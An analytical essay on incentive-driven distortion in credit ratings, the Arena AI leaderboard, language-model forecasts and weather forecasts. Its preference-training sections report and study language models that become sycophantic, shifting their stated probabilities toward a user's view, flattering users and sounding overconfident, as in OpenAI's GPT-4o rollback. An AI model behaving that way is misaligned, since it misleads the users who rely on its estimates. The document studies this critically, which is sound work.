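Moody's began charging issuers for bond ratings in 1970, while S&P charged investors until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P switched. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while investors paid S&P, then rose after the switch until the two no longer differed. The increase appeared only among bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality, where the conflict of interest was greater.

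This shows that S&P's ratings went up, but not that they became less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies became relatively better and faster at predicting default after they began charging issuers. S&P may have been too harsh before 1974, for example because it had less information about the companies. Comparing two agencies' ratings can't show which agency was right.

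The evidence on competition is useful because it includes defaults. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, studied the rise of Fitch, the third large agency. As Fitch grew, ratings from Moody's and S&P went up, moved less closely with bond yields, and became worse at predicting default. The weaker prediction of default shows that the ratings didn't go up because they had become more accurate. Fitch may still have gained business where ratings were getting worse for other reasons. The pattern also depends on the entrant. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* found that, in ratings of governments from 2000 to 2016, S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after a smaller agency, DBRS, did.

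Neither test shows what an agency privately believed. Griffin and Tang (2012) came closer in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* by studying 916 collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO pools debts and sells claims on them in slices called tranches, and holders of the AAA tranche are paid first. An agency's model calculated how large that tranche could safely be, and the agency then approved an actual size. In the working paper, Griffin and Tang report that actual AAA tranches were on average 12.1% larger than the model implied.

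The likely reasons for an adjustment didn't explain the pattern, though the analysts might have known something that the model left out. CDOs for which the model allowed only a small AAA tranche got the largest increases, which is what an issuer trying to sell as much AAA debt as possible would want. CDOs with larger adjustments were also downgraded more severely later. This is good evidence that the published ratings departed from the agency's own calculations, though a model's output isn't quite the same as what its users believe.

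Shopping alone doesn't explain the CDO ratings. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* found that tranches rated AAA by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those with only one AAA rating. If shopping were the only cause, the tranches with one rating should have been riskier, because the other agency might have refused to rate them AAA. The paper also found that agencies adjusted their results upward when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient, which looks like catering.

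Competition from an agency paid by investors might improve the ratings that issuers pay for. Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality of issuer-paid rating*, compared S&P's ratings of each company before and after Egan-Jones, then an investor-paid agency, began to cover it. S&P's ratings became more responsive to credit risk, and its rating changes carried more information. One explanation is that S&P feared embarrassment. Another is that it had more information to work with. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Managerial Information Disclosure* found that managers volunteered more bad news once Egan-Jones covered their company.

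Who pays a particular rating agency is a poor guide to how strict or accurate it is. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, compared Egan-Jones, which is paid by investors, with three agencies paid by issuers. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and no more accurate. Having investors pay every agency therefore wouldn't guarantee better ratings.

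### When the investor wants a high rating

US life insurers often have a reason to prefer a high rating, although the argument for having investors pay for ratings is that investors want the truth. Regulators make insurers hold capital against each bond, and more of it when the rating is lower. According to The Royal Gazette's *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds*, a $100 million bond rated BBB requires about $1.5 million, less than half the charge for BB+ or BB. *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies*, a theoretical paper, suggests that this kind of reliance by regulators has distorted ratings more than who pays for them.

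Insurers can satisfy the rule with a private letter rating, which the agency doesn't publish. By the end of 2025 they held about $481 billion of privately rated assets, some 12% of their rated credit, up from less than 2% in 2018. Smaller agencies issue most of these ratings. Institutional Investor cites International Monetary Fund figures showing that the three largest agencies rated roughly 1,000 private securities in both 2019 and 2023, while the number rated by specialized firms rose from about 2,000 to about 7,000.

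A 2021 reform made a bond's exact grade more valuable to insurers by cutting the capital charge on AAA bonds from 0.39% to 0.16% and raising the charge on A− bonds from 0.39% to 1.02%. Gschossmann, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Giving Life to Private (Rated) Credit*, found that the insurers whose charges rose most then bought more privately rated bonds, especially if they were short of capital. Among bonds from the same issuer in the same quarter, privately rated bonds had capital charges 1.9 percentage points lower than publicly rated ones. Privately rated bonds also paid about 0.95 percentage points more interest than publicly rated bonds with the same grade. The reform made the affected insurers' portfolios safer on paper, but correcting for the inflated ratings removed roughly half of the improvement.

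Investors also demand higher interest on bonds that are hard to sell, so higher interest alone doesn't prove that a rating is wrong. Drexler and Polacek therefore compared default rates too. Privately rated bonds paid 1.26 percentage points more interest than comparable publicly rated ones, about the gap between A− and BBB−, which is three notches lower. Their default rate was 0.5 points higher, equivalent to only about one notch. Among the safer half of the bonds, the difference in default rates was 1.3 points, or three notches, while the riskier half showed no clear difference. The default comparisons are based on 64 defaults among privately rated issues and 172 among publicly rated ones.

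Once Drexler and Polacek controlled for the interest each bond paid, having a private rating no longer predicted default. Buyers had apparently allowed for the inflated grades. But the capital rule was based on those grades, so the inflation still mattered for an insurer's solvency.

The Royal Gazette describes a Columbia Business School study which found that privately rated assets were about twice as likely to suffer a credit loss as publicly rated ones with the same grade. That implies private ratings are inflated by two to three notches. Cox, Giacone and Halverstadt (2026), of the agency KBRA, objected that the study counts accounting write-downs instead of defaults, treats a $1 loss like a loss of millions, and doesn't distinguish between rating agencies. They add that the strongest results come from speculative-grade bonds, which make up about a tenth of the private ratings. Even on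 the study's own assumptions, the capital shortfall is only about 0.5% of the industry's total capital.

KBRA sells private ratings, so it has an obvious interest in the answer, but its objections are reasonable. The Chicago study partly answers the first by using a measure much closer to default. However, it finds the gap among safer bonds, where KBRA considers the Columbia evidence weakest. The evidence that some ratings are inflated is therefore stronger than the evidence on how much they are inflated or which bonds are affected.

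Selection among honest ratings could explain part of it. Staff at the regulators' association, the NAIC, compared their own ratings of 109 securities with private ratings the securities received later. The private ratings were three notches higher on average, though the NAIC withdrew the report after the industry objected. An insurer has little reason to seek a second rating unless it expects a better one. If the staff and the agencies were all unbiased, and insurers switched only when the second rating was higher, the average gap would be 1.13 times the typical error of a single rating. A three-notch gap would then require a typical error of about 2.7 notches on each side. That is a large error for unbiased raters, so selection alone seems an unlikely explanation.

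### How votes become a score

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena, is the AI ranking that most resembles a credit rating. It began as a Berkeley research project in 2023. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better one.

A simple win rate would favor models that happened to face weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model a score R. On the scale familiar from chess ratings, the chance that model A beats model B is

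1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

The fitting procedure finds the scores that make the recorded votes most likely. The gap between two scores is the log-odds of winning, rescaled. A lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning the next vote, and a lead of 17 points means 52%. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the model gives A a 69% chance against C, even if no vote has compared them directly.

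In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues point out that this works only if preferences are consistent in that way, the comparisons link all the models, and the results aren't a biased sample. They studied about 2 million votes on 243 models and argued that private testing biased the sample. A company could enter several unreleased versions of a model under false names, see how each scored, and publish only the best. Among entries from January to March 2025, they identified 27 such versions from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google. They found none from academic laboratories.

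### How much private testing adds

The arithmetic for bonds also applies here, with more raters. Suppose a company enters several equally good versions, so their scores differ only because of chance in the votes. If each version faces evenly matched opponents whose scores are already known, the standard deviation of its score is about 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6 points after 3,000. The table shows how far the best score is expected to exceed the true score.

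| Versions tested | Excess, in σ | After 1,000 votes each | After 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 3 | 0.85 | 9 points | 5 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table. Singh and colleagues had simulated much larger gains, giving about 100 points for 10 versions in one part of their paper and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. For gains that large, the versions' scores would need standard deviations of about 65 and 27 points, far more than chance in the votes would produce. LMArena objected that the spread in the simulation was arbitrary.

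The disagreement is mostly about σ, and there is a little evidence on it. Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice, and it scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was noise. That is correct, since margins of about 21 points imply a typical gap of 12 points between identical models. But a company that publishes only the better score is exploiting that noise. Two versions that did differ scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. One pair can't establish the usual spread, but it suggests that σ is well above 6 points when the versions are different.

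Picking the highest rating has a different effect when the spread in ratings comes from real differences than when it comes from noise. An issuer that picks the better of two ratings is still selling the same bond, so the whole gain is error. But when a company picks the best of 27 versions of a model, part of the gain may be real, because it can release the version people preferred. The Decoder reported that the operator called helping models adapt to millions of people's preferences "a positive thing."

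This defense works only if the company releases the version it tested. Willison (2025) quotes the operator as calling Meta's highly ranked Llama 4 entry "a customized model to optimize for human preference." The operator then added the version Meta had released and said Meta should have been clearer about the difference. Readers could not have learned how good the released version was from any number of votes on the customized one.

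Testing also gives companies data. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all the data on the site. When they trained a model with a mixture containing 70% Arena data, its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena answered that ArenaHard has 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the result says nothing certain about human votes. The experiment does suggest that a model can learn the style of a ranking's questions without improving much elsewhere. (A later section covers training models on users' preferences.)

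Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Many of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this. LMArena denied favoring large companies. It said any developer could test several versions and that its policy had been public since March 2024. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI.

### What Arena changed

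In its reply, LMArena promised that if a company had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, it would mark the resulting score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in after release. Fresh votes help because they come after the selection. But if LMArena counts old and new votes together, adding 2,000 new votes to 3,000 old ones would only cut a 14-point bias to about 9 points.

Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, is broader but less specific about the number of votes required. A model that a company tested anonymously before release keeps a "preliminary" score until it has "enough" fresh votes, however many versions the company tried. For an early public release on the site, the developer must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if the two differ. Arena also publishes a list of retired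 models, after Singh and colleagues found that 205 models had almost stopped appearing while only 47 were officially listed as retired.

Companies may still test several versions, and Arena still sends them the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked it to publish every score and to limit the number of versions, perhaps to three at a time. Because some scores remain unpublished, readers don't know how many versions were tested and can't use the table to correct a preliminary score. It is easier to wait until the preliminary label is removed.

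Arena's business has changed more than its policy. In September 2025, it began selling detailed evaluations to AI developers and other companies. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue by June 2026. *Nearly Doubled in Ten Months* (IT之家, 2026, in Chinese) reports that investors valued the company at $3.1 billion in October. Arena described itself as a neutral third party when it announced the funding. It now earns money from companies whose models it ranks, much as Moody's and S&P earn money from the issuers they rate. There is no published evidence that payments have changed any scores.

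### How far the comparison with credit ratings goes

It would be harder for Arena than for a credit agency to favor the companies it rates. Its raters are members of the public who don't know which models they are judging, and developers don't pay them. To favor a customer, Arena would have to act indirectly through its rules for testing, sampling or retiring models. Outsiders can check some of this because Arena publishes its ranking code and a fraction of its votes, but they can't check the private tests.

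Arena can also correct a lucky score within weeks by collecting more votes, whereas investors may wait years for enough defaults to show that a bond rating was too generous.

Shopping carries over more directly, including to companies that sell forecasts. Suppose a vendor tries ten equally accurate versions of its forecasting system on the same 100 resolved questions and advertises the best Brier score. If the squared errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 per question and the versions' scores have a correlation of 0.9, the advertised version will look about 0.01 better than it is, on average. Moving every forecast ten percentage points away from an honest estimate would worsen the expected Brier score by the same amount. A buyer can ask how many versions the vendor tried, or test the advertised one on new questions.

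The comparison between credit ratings and Arena scores is weakest on what they predict. A credit rating predicts whether a borrower will default, so it can eventually turn out to be wrong. An Arena score predicts votes, and it can do so perfectly even if voters prefer a confident wrong answer to a correct one. If users voted on forecasts, they might well favor the one closest to their own view. More votes would then measure that preference more precisely without making the winning forecast more accurate.

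## Read probabilities from language models trained on approval

Developers also train language models on votes like Arena's, and a model trained this way may give percentages that people like instead of accurate ones.

### How preference training works

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company prepares a model for ChatGPT. OpenAI starts with a base model, which has already learned to predict text, and trains it on examples of ideal answers. Next, in reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some signals measure whether an answer is correct or safe, and others measure whether users like it.

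Preference training covers the signals based on what people like. It usually has three steps:

1. People compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one.
2. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. It gives each answer a score, often using the Bradley-Terry formula behind Arena's rankings.
3. Developers adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, while keeping it fairly close to its earlier behavior.

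Raters can look up a fact before choosing, but not the outcome of a forecast, so they can only reward a forecast for seeming plausible, well argued or agreeable. (Training on outcomes, which a later section covers, avoids this problem.)

Preference training could push a model's probabilities toward the user's own view or make them overconfident. It could also make copies of a model answer more alike, which would make their agreement weaker evidence.

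### Token probabilities and written percentages

A language model produces text in pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability. A model asked to answer only "yes" or "no" to whether the bill will pass might give "yes" a token probability of 70%. The same model might write "60%" when asked for a percentage. The written figure is itself a string of tokens and need not match the 70%.

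Neither a model's token probabilities nor its written percentages are automatically the better estimate. As *CALIBER* (2026) points out, token probabilities describe the next piece of text, not whether the answer as a whole is correct. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that, before any calibration training, models write only a few different percentages, and these separate right answers from wrong ones less well than token probabilities do.

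Training after the base stage can make both a model's token probabilities and its written percentages less reliable. In the best-known early case, OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's token probabilities were well calibrated before this training and less so afterward. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes the same decline as a general pattern. It also cites 2023 research in which instruction-trained models' written percentages were better calibrated than their token probabilities, though later work found the written percentages overconfident too.

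*Position* (2026), a paper on self-consistency in language models, still describes modern models as often overconfident and says that reinforcement learning can make their calibration worse. Training on approval is one possible cause, and another is rewarding only correct answers. That reward ignores stated confidence, so a model isn't penalized for writing "99%" next to a wrong answer.

A model's internal activity may also contain better information than its written answer. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that reads an estimate of accuracy from that activity and steers the written confidence to match it. This lowered calibration error substantially. The internal estimate differs from the written confidence much like an estimate differs from a quote. Customers of a commercial chatbot can't use the method because they see only the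 text.

### Toward the user's view

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user's stated or implied view even when that makes its answers less accurate. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) concludes that preference training increases sycophancy only if agreeing answers earn more reward than corrections do. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard form of preference training.

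Suppose a user says she thinks the bill has an 80% chance of passing. Before preference training, the model answers 80% in 30 of 100 attempts and 60% in the other 70. People who compare the two answers choose the 80% answer six times in ten, so the reward model scores that answer higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

Idealized training multiplies each answer's probability by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β is the strength of the training, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The odds of the agreeing answer therefore grow by a factor of 1.5^β. The table shows how often the model would agree with the user in this case and in two variations.

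| Strength β | Raters choose agreement 60% of the time | Raters choose agreement 40% of the time | As in the first case, but the model agreed only 1% of the time at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 1% |
| 1 | 39% | 22% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 59% | 11% | 3% |
| 5 | 76% | 5% | 7% |

With β at 3, the average answer in the first case rises from 66% to 72%. The result resembles the earlier blend of the company's estimate and the user's view, but each user still sees either 60% or 80%.

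The same training reduces sycophancy when raters prefer corrections, and has little effect when the model almost never agreed with users before training. Forecasts may therefore be more prone to sycophancy than factual answers, because a model is more likely to vary between 60% and 80% on whether a bill will pass than to vary in its answer on the capital of France. This is an inference from the formula, since Shapira and colleagues tested factual questions.

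Agreeing answers can win most comparisons and still earn less reward on average. Suppose the agreeing answer wins 60% of the time in nine out of ten kinds of comparison, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where it contains an obvious blunder. It wins 54% of comparisons overall, but its average score is about 0.09 lower because the formula gives a near-certain loss far more weight than a narrow win. Strong training can also reverse the direction of the effect if a few agreeing answers have exceptionally high scores.

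Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. The answers that agreed scored higher on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of answers increased, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreement scored higher and fell on the others.

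So approval pushed toward the truth on most of these questions. The proof also assumes unlimited data and perfect optimization, which real training lacks. A penalty on agreement (0.41 in the example) would cancel the effect, but developers would first need a reliable way to detect agreement.

Shapira and colleagues also suspect that sycophancy gets worse when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answers, because people favor answers that match their own beliefs. They haven't tested this. If they are right, thumbs-up ratings are a riskier signal than ratings from independent raters, because they come from the person who asked.

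Their experiments count agreement as yes or no. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) measured how far the model's written probability moves when a user gives an opinion. Some movement can be reasonable, because the opinion may be evidence. They therefore asked each question with no opinion, with a named third person's opinion, and with the same opinion from the user. They counted the extra movement from the third person's version to the user's as sycophancy. The next table gives average shifts in log-odds when they asked each question once. The number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters.

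| Model | Shift for a third person | Extra shift for the user | What the extra shift does to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 | 83% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 | 74% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 | 68% |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 | 65% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 | 62% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 62% |

The extra shift was statistically significant for all six models but small for the two commercial ones. A stranger's opinion moved GPT-4o mini about four times as far as the extra shift from attributing that opinion to the user. The total shift was 0.40, enough to raise a probability from 60% to 69%. A stranger with no stated expertise is weak evidence about most things, so the narrow definition of sycophancy may understate the problem.

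Atwell and colleagues also checked whether the shift took models further from Bayes' rule, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence. Suppose a model gives the bill a 60% chance of passing, and puts the chance of a committee chair's endorsement at 80% if the bill will pass and 40% if it won't. After the endorsement, its estimate should be 0.48/(0.48 + 0.16), or 75%. If it gives 80%, a shift of 0.3 in log-odds toward an optimistic user's view takes it to 84%, further from 75%. If it gives 70%, the same shift takes it to 76% and almost removes the error.

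The typical (root-mean-square) gap from the Bayesian answer rose from 29 to 33 percentage points for the 3B Llama, fell from 20 to 18 for GPT-4o mini and hardly changed for Claude Haiku. The gaps were large even without an opinion in the prompt. They measure only how well a model's answers fit together, so a model could be perfectly Bayesian and still wrong. Only one of the three tasks was a kind of forecasting, predicting how a conversation such as a negotiation would end. The others were moral and cultural judgments.

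*BASIL* doesn't compare models before and after ordinary preference training, so it can't show that approval caused the shifts. It does show that the training method alone doesn't cause them. Atwell and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of preference training, but marked the more Bayesian of two answers as preferred. The smallest Llama's extra shift for the user fell from 1.16 to 0.41.

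A user who wants a model's own estimate should therefore leave opinions out of the question, including other people's. (A later section explains how to test a tool for this.)

### Toward sounding sure

People may also prefer answers that sound confident. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that reward models gave higher scores to answers with high stated confidence, regardless of their quality, and that language models sounded more overconfident after preference training. In a forecast, this would push 80% toward 95% and 20% toward 5%.

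Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, tried to produce the effect. He trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, with a reward of +1 for agreeing with a planted wrong answer and −1 for contradicting it, plus up to 0.5 for confident language. On 1,000 multiple-choice questions, calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from 0.097 to 0.103. A difference that large would occur by chance about 38% of the time, so this is very weak evidence of harm.

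The experiment may have been too mild. In a small check before training, the model corrected the planted answer in two of three cases, and two passes through the training data may not have changed it much. Sahoo also measured confidence from the token probabilities of the options A to D, so we don't know what percentages the model would have written.

Rescaling removed much of the error. Sahoo fitted a correction on 200 of the questions and tested it on the other 800. On those, the sycophantic model's calibration error fell from 0.107 to 0.042 and the original model's fell from 0.101 to 0.060, so the sycophantic model ended up better calibrated than the one it came from. A control model trained on correct answers did slightly better, at 0.037. Sahoo uses "collapse", a strong word for these results, to describe where the trend might lead.

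A buyer with enough resolved questions could fit a similar correction to a forecasting tool. This correction would work on a distortion that is the same for everyone, such as general overconfidence. But if the tool shifts its forecasts toward 80% for one user and toward 30% for another, no single correction can undo both.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found a different error in real forecasts. The probabilities that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave for 568 resolved Metaculus questions were, on average, 7 to 14 percentage points too high. Overconfidence alone wouldn't explain this, because it would also push low forecasts lower. The models are old, and some had probably seen the outcomes in training, which would make them look better at forecasting than they were.

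This bias is hard to attribute to training on approval. Before ChatGPT was released, human forecasters' errors on Metaculus already followed a similar pattern across subjects, with a correlation of 0.87. Spiro argues that the models picked up human biases from their training text. The comparison covers only five subjects, so it is suggestive at best.

### Copies that make the same mistakes

Many AI forecasting systems ask a model the same question several times and average the answers. This helps most when the errors are independent. If N forecasters are equally accurate and each pair's errors have a correlation of ρ, their average is worth

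N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. When ρ is 0.70, ten copies are worth about 1.4, and even a million copies can't get past 1/0.70, or 1.43.

That 0.70 comes from Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*. They had ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct bet against one another on factual questions with two possible answers. The market was right 67.6% of the time and a single copy was right 70.2% of the time, a difference within the margin of error. Using 40 copies didn't help.

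Begin and colleagues looked for the cause in Tulu 3, a family of open models whose developers published versions from before and after preference training with DPO. The table also shows what ten copies would be worth under the formula.

| Model | Error correlation | Ten copies are worth | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, before | 0.56 | 1.7 | 64.4% |
| Tulu 3 8B, after | 0.80 | 1.2 | 66.7% |
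| Tulu 3 70B, before | 0.47 | 1.9 | 67.9% |
| Tulu 3 70B, after | 0.75 | 1.3 | 78.1% |

This is fairly good evidence that preference training makes copies more alike. A third pair of models, from Princeton, showed an even larger increase in similarity, though its starting version was barely better than guessing. But ten copies were worth fewer than two forecasters before preference training, so most of the redundancy comes from something else. In the larger Tulu model, accuracy also rose by ten points, which probably matters more to a user than the lost diversity.

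The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions rather than forecasts. Copies of a model share the same knowledge, so if one has learned a popular myth, the others probably have too. A forecast about a bill depends more on judgment and on what the model finds on the web, and both can vary between runs.

Averaging forecasts from copies of a model helps somewhat. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), averaging ten runs of GPT-5.1 with web search lowered the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.142. The squared error of an average forecast equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus their average squared distance from the average, so the 0.010 improvement implies that the runs differed from their average by about ten percentage points. Averaging removes this noise, but if every forecast is shifted ten points toward the user's view, the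 average is shifted by the same amount.

Switching to another company's model is a better way to get a second opinion, although models from different companies also resemble one another. Begin and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.40 between model families. At that correlation, ten forecasters provide only as much information as 2.2 independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports nearly the same figure for nine models that judged short texts.

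Spiro found a much higher correlation on forecasts, an average of 0.77 among his three models, and called the models a single oracle with noise. That goes too far, because he measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who gave the true probability on every question would have errors with a correlation of 1, even though neither had made a mistake.

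In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by testing which combinations of newer models scored best on 113 Metaculus questions. The best combination of five forecasts used two from a version of gpt-oss-120b trained on forecasting questions and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Excluding Grok 4 lowered the score by about 1.7 points on the scale from Mantic's earlier test, where perfect foresight earns 100. Excluding GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1, because each could replace the other. Grok 4 was only third best on its own, but its forecasts differed more from the rest.

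The study has no confidence intervals, and its authors work for Mantic, which sells forecasts. Still, it is sensible for someone paying for five forecasts to get them from different models, and to treat agreement between GPT-5 and Gemini as little more than one opinion.

### The GPT-4o update

ChatGPT provides the clearest case of an approval reward changing a deployed product. OpenAI finished rolling out an update to its GPT-4o model on April 25, 2025, and users quickly complained that the model flattered them. On April 27, the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

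In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback." In a second explanation, on May 2, it said that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, which had looked good separately, together weakened the main reward signal that had been "holding sycophancy in check."

The new version did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations and in A/B tests, in which a small share of users tried it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the model because the users had responded well. The company later called this the wrong decision and promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about behavior block a release.

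*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. By April 2025, the share of users who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure at OpenAI. Engineers had narrowed many candidate updates down to a handful, and four employees said A/B tests showed that users of the winning version, known internally as HH, were more likely to return each day. A company spokesperson said OpenAI watches return rates because they show that ChatGPT is useful.

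The withdrawal didn't remove all of the sycophancy. OpenAI went back to a version from March, which was one of the last couple of updates that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called too sycophantic. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default model in August and was less validating, but some users found it cold. In October, according to four employees, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

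The company used thumbs ratings in training and return rates to help choose among finished versions, much as an issuer chooses among credit ratings. Picking one version out of a handful shapes the product less than training on millions of ratings does, but it can still favor a version that agrees with people, even if nobody set out to build one.

OpenAI said that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Even if users leave their opinion out of a question, the forecast may still lean toward it if ChatGPT has stored it from an earlier conversation, so it is safer to ask with memory switched off.

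Neither OpenAI's accounts nor the *Times* investigation reports what happened to the model's probabilities. No public study appears to have examined a deployed forecasting product trained on retention, so the claim that such training distorts commercial forecasts is still an inference from chatbots and laboratory experiments. A vendor that truthfully says it never trained its model on retention could still have picked the version that kept the most subscribers, so a buyer should ask about both training and version selection.

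## Spot forecasts adjusted to hold or balance an audience

Some publishers take no bets and sell no ratings, but still watch how people react to their forecasts. Rain forecasts are a good place to look for any resulting distortion, because forecasters issue them daily and soon learn whether it rained.

### Rain on The Weather Channel

Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, compared the channel's online rain probabilities with the rain recorded at 42 US locations from November 2004 to January 2006. When the same-day forecast was 20%, it rained only 5.5% of the time. Forecasts from 40% to 90% were well calibrated. The same-day forecasts averaged 23.2%, while it rained 18.0% of the time. More than a quarter of them were 20%, and these account for about four-fifths of the gap.

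Meteorologists call this a wet bias. The usual explanation comes from a 2012 article by the forecaster Nate Silver, quoted in *tut tut tut looks like rain* (Sharp, 2012). People don't mind when a predicted shower fails to arrive, but they curse the forecaster when unexpected rain ruins a picnic. Bruce Rose, a former vice president of The Weather Channel, told Silver that if its forecasts had no bias, "we'd probably be in trouble."

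According to figures from Silver's book reported in Graph Paper Diaries' *the signal and the noise chapter 4* (2016), when forecasters gave a 100% chance of rain, it rained about 98% of the time for the government's National Weather Service, 92% for The Weather Channel and 68% for local television. In a passage quoted by Econlib, Silver writes that the bias grows as forecasts become more consumer-facing and is probably deliberate.

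Bickel and Kim suspected the company's editing software instead. Its meteorologists changed the description of the weather, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder," rather than typing in a new probability. A program then made the smallest change to the underlying numbers that would fit the new description. Any chance up to 29% counted as dry, so the program seemed to treat 5% and 20% as nearly the same. Rose also explained this process to Bickel and Kim, so he is a source for both explanations.

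A simple model helps to separate them. Suppose the publisher minimizes a Brier penalty in which unexpected rain counts w times as much as unexpected sunshine. If the honest estimate is p, the best number to publish is

r = wp/(wp + 1 − p).

Turning 5.5% into 20% requires a w of about 4.3. With the same w, a published 70% would mean a true chance of 35%, yet The Weather Channel's 70% forecasts were well calibrated. A constant dislike of unexpected rain therefore can't explain all the forecasts. The company might have raised only the low ones, where users would otherwise leave their umbrellas at home, but the software also explains that pattern.

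The same-day forecasts were 8.6 percentage points too high from April to September and 2.9 points too high in the other months. This difference doesn't establish the cause either, because people plan picnics in summer, but forecasters are also more likely to add "isolated thunder" then.

There is better evidence of intent for another distortion, the avoidance of 50% forecasts. According to *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011), The Weather Channel avoided them because it believed users would take them as an admission of ignorance. In the earlier data, only 95 of its 16,815 eight-day forecasts were 50%, while 4,082 were 60%. Yet it rained about 21% of the time, so an honest 50% would have told users that rain was much more likely than usual. Rounding it up to 60% worsens the expected Brier score by 0.01.

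### Did the wet bias last?

The 2011 study covered almost 13 million forecasts that three providers made between November 2008 and October 2010. By then, The Weather Channel's forecasts for one to nine days ahead gave an average 20.8% chance of rain, and it rained about 22% of the time. Errors at particular forecast percentages don't show up in the overall figures. The table, from the companion tables *What's the chance of rain?* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011), shows how often it rained after each one-day-ahead forecast in two regions. "Warm" means April to September.

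| Forecast | Southeast, warm | Southeast, cool | Northeast, warm | Northeast, cool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 6% | 4% | 4% |
| 20% | 12% | 13% | 11% | 11% |
| 30% | 26% | 32% | 31% | 19% |
| 50% | 57% | 63% | 59% | 45% |
| 70% | 86% | 87% | 87% | 77% |
| 90% | 84% | 94% | 91% | 86% |

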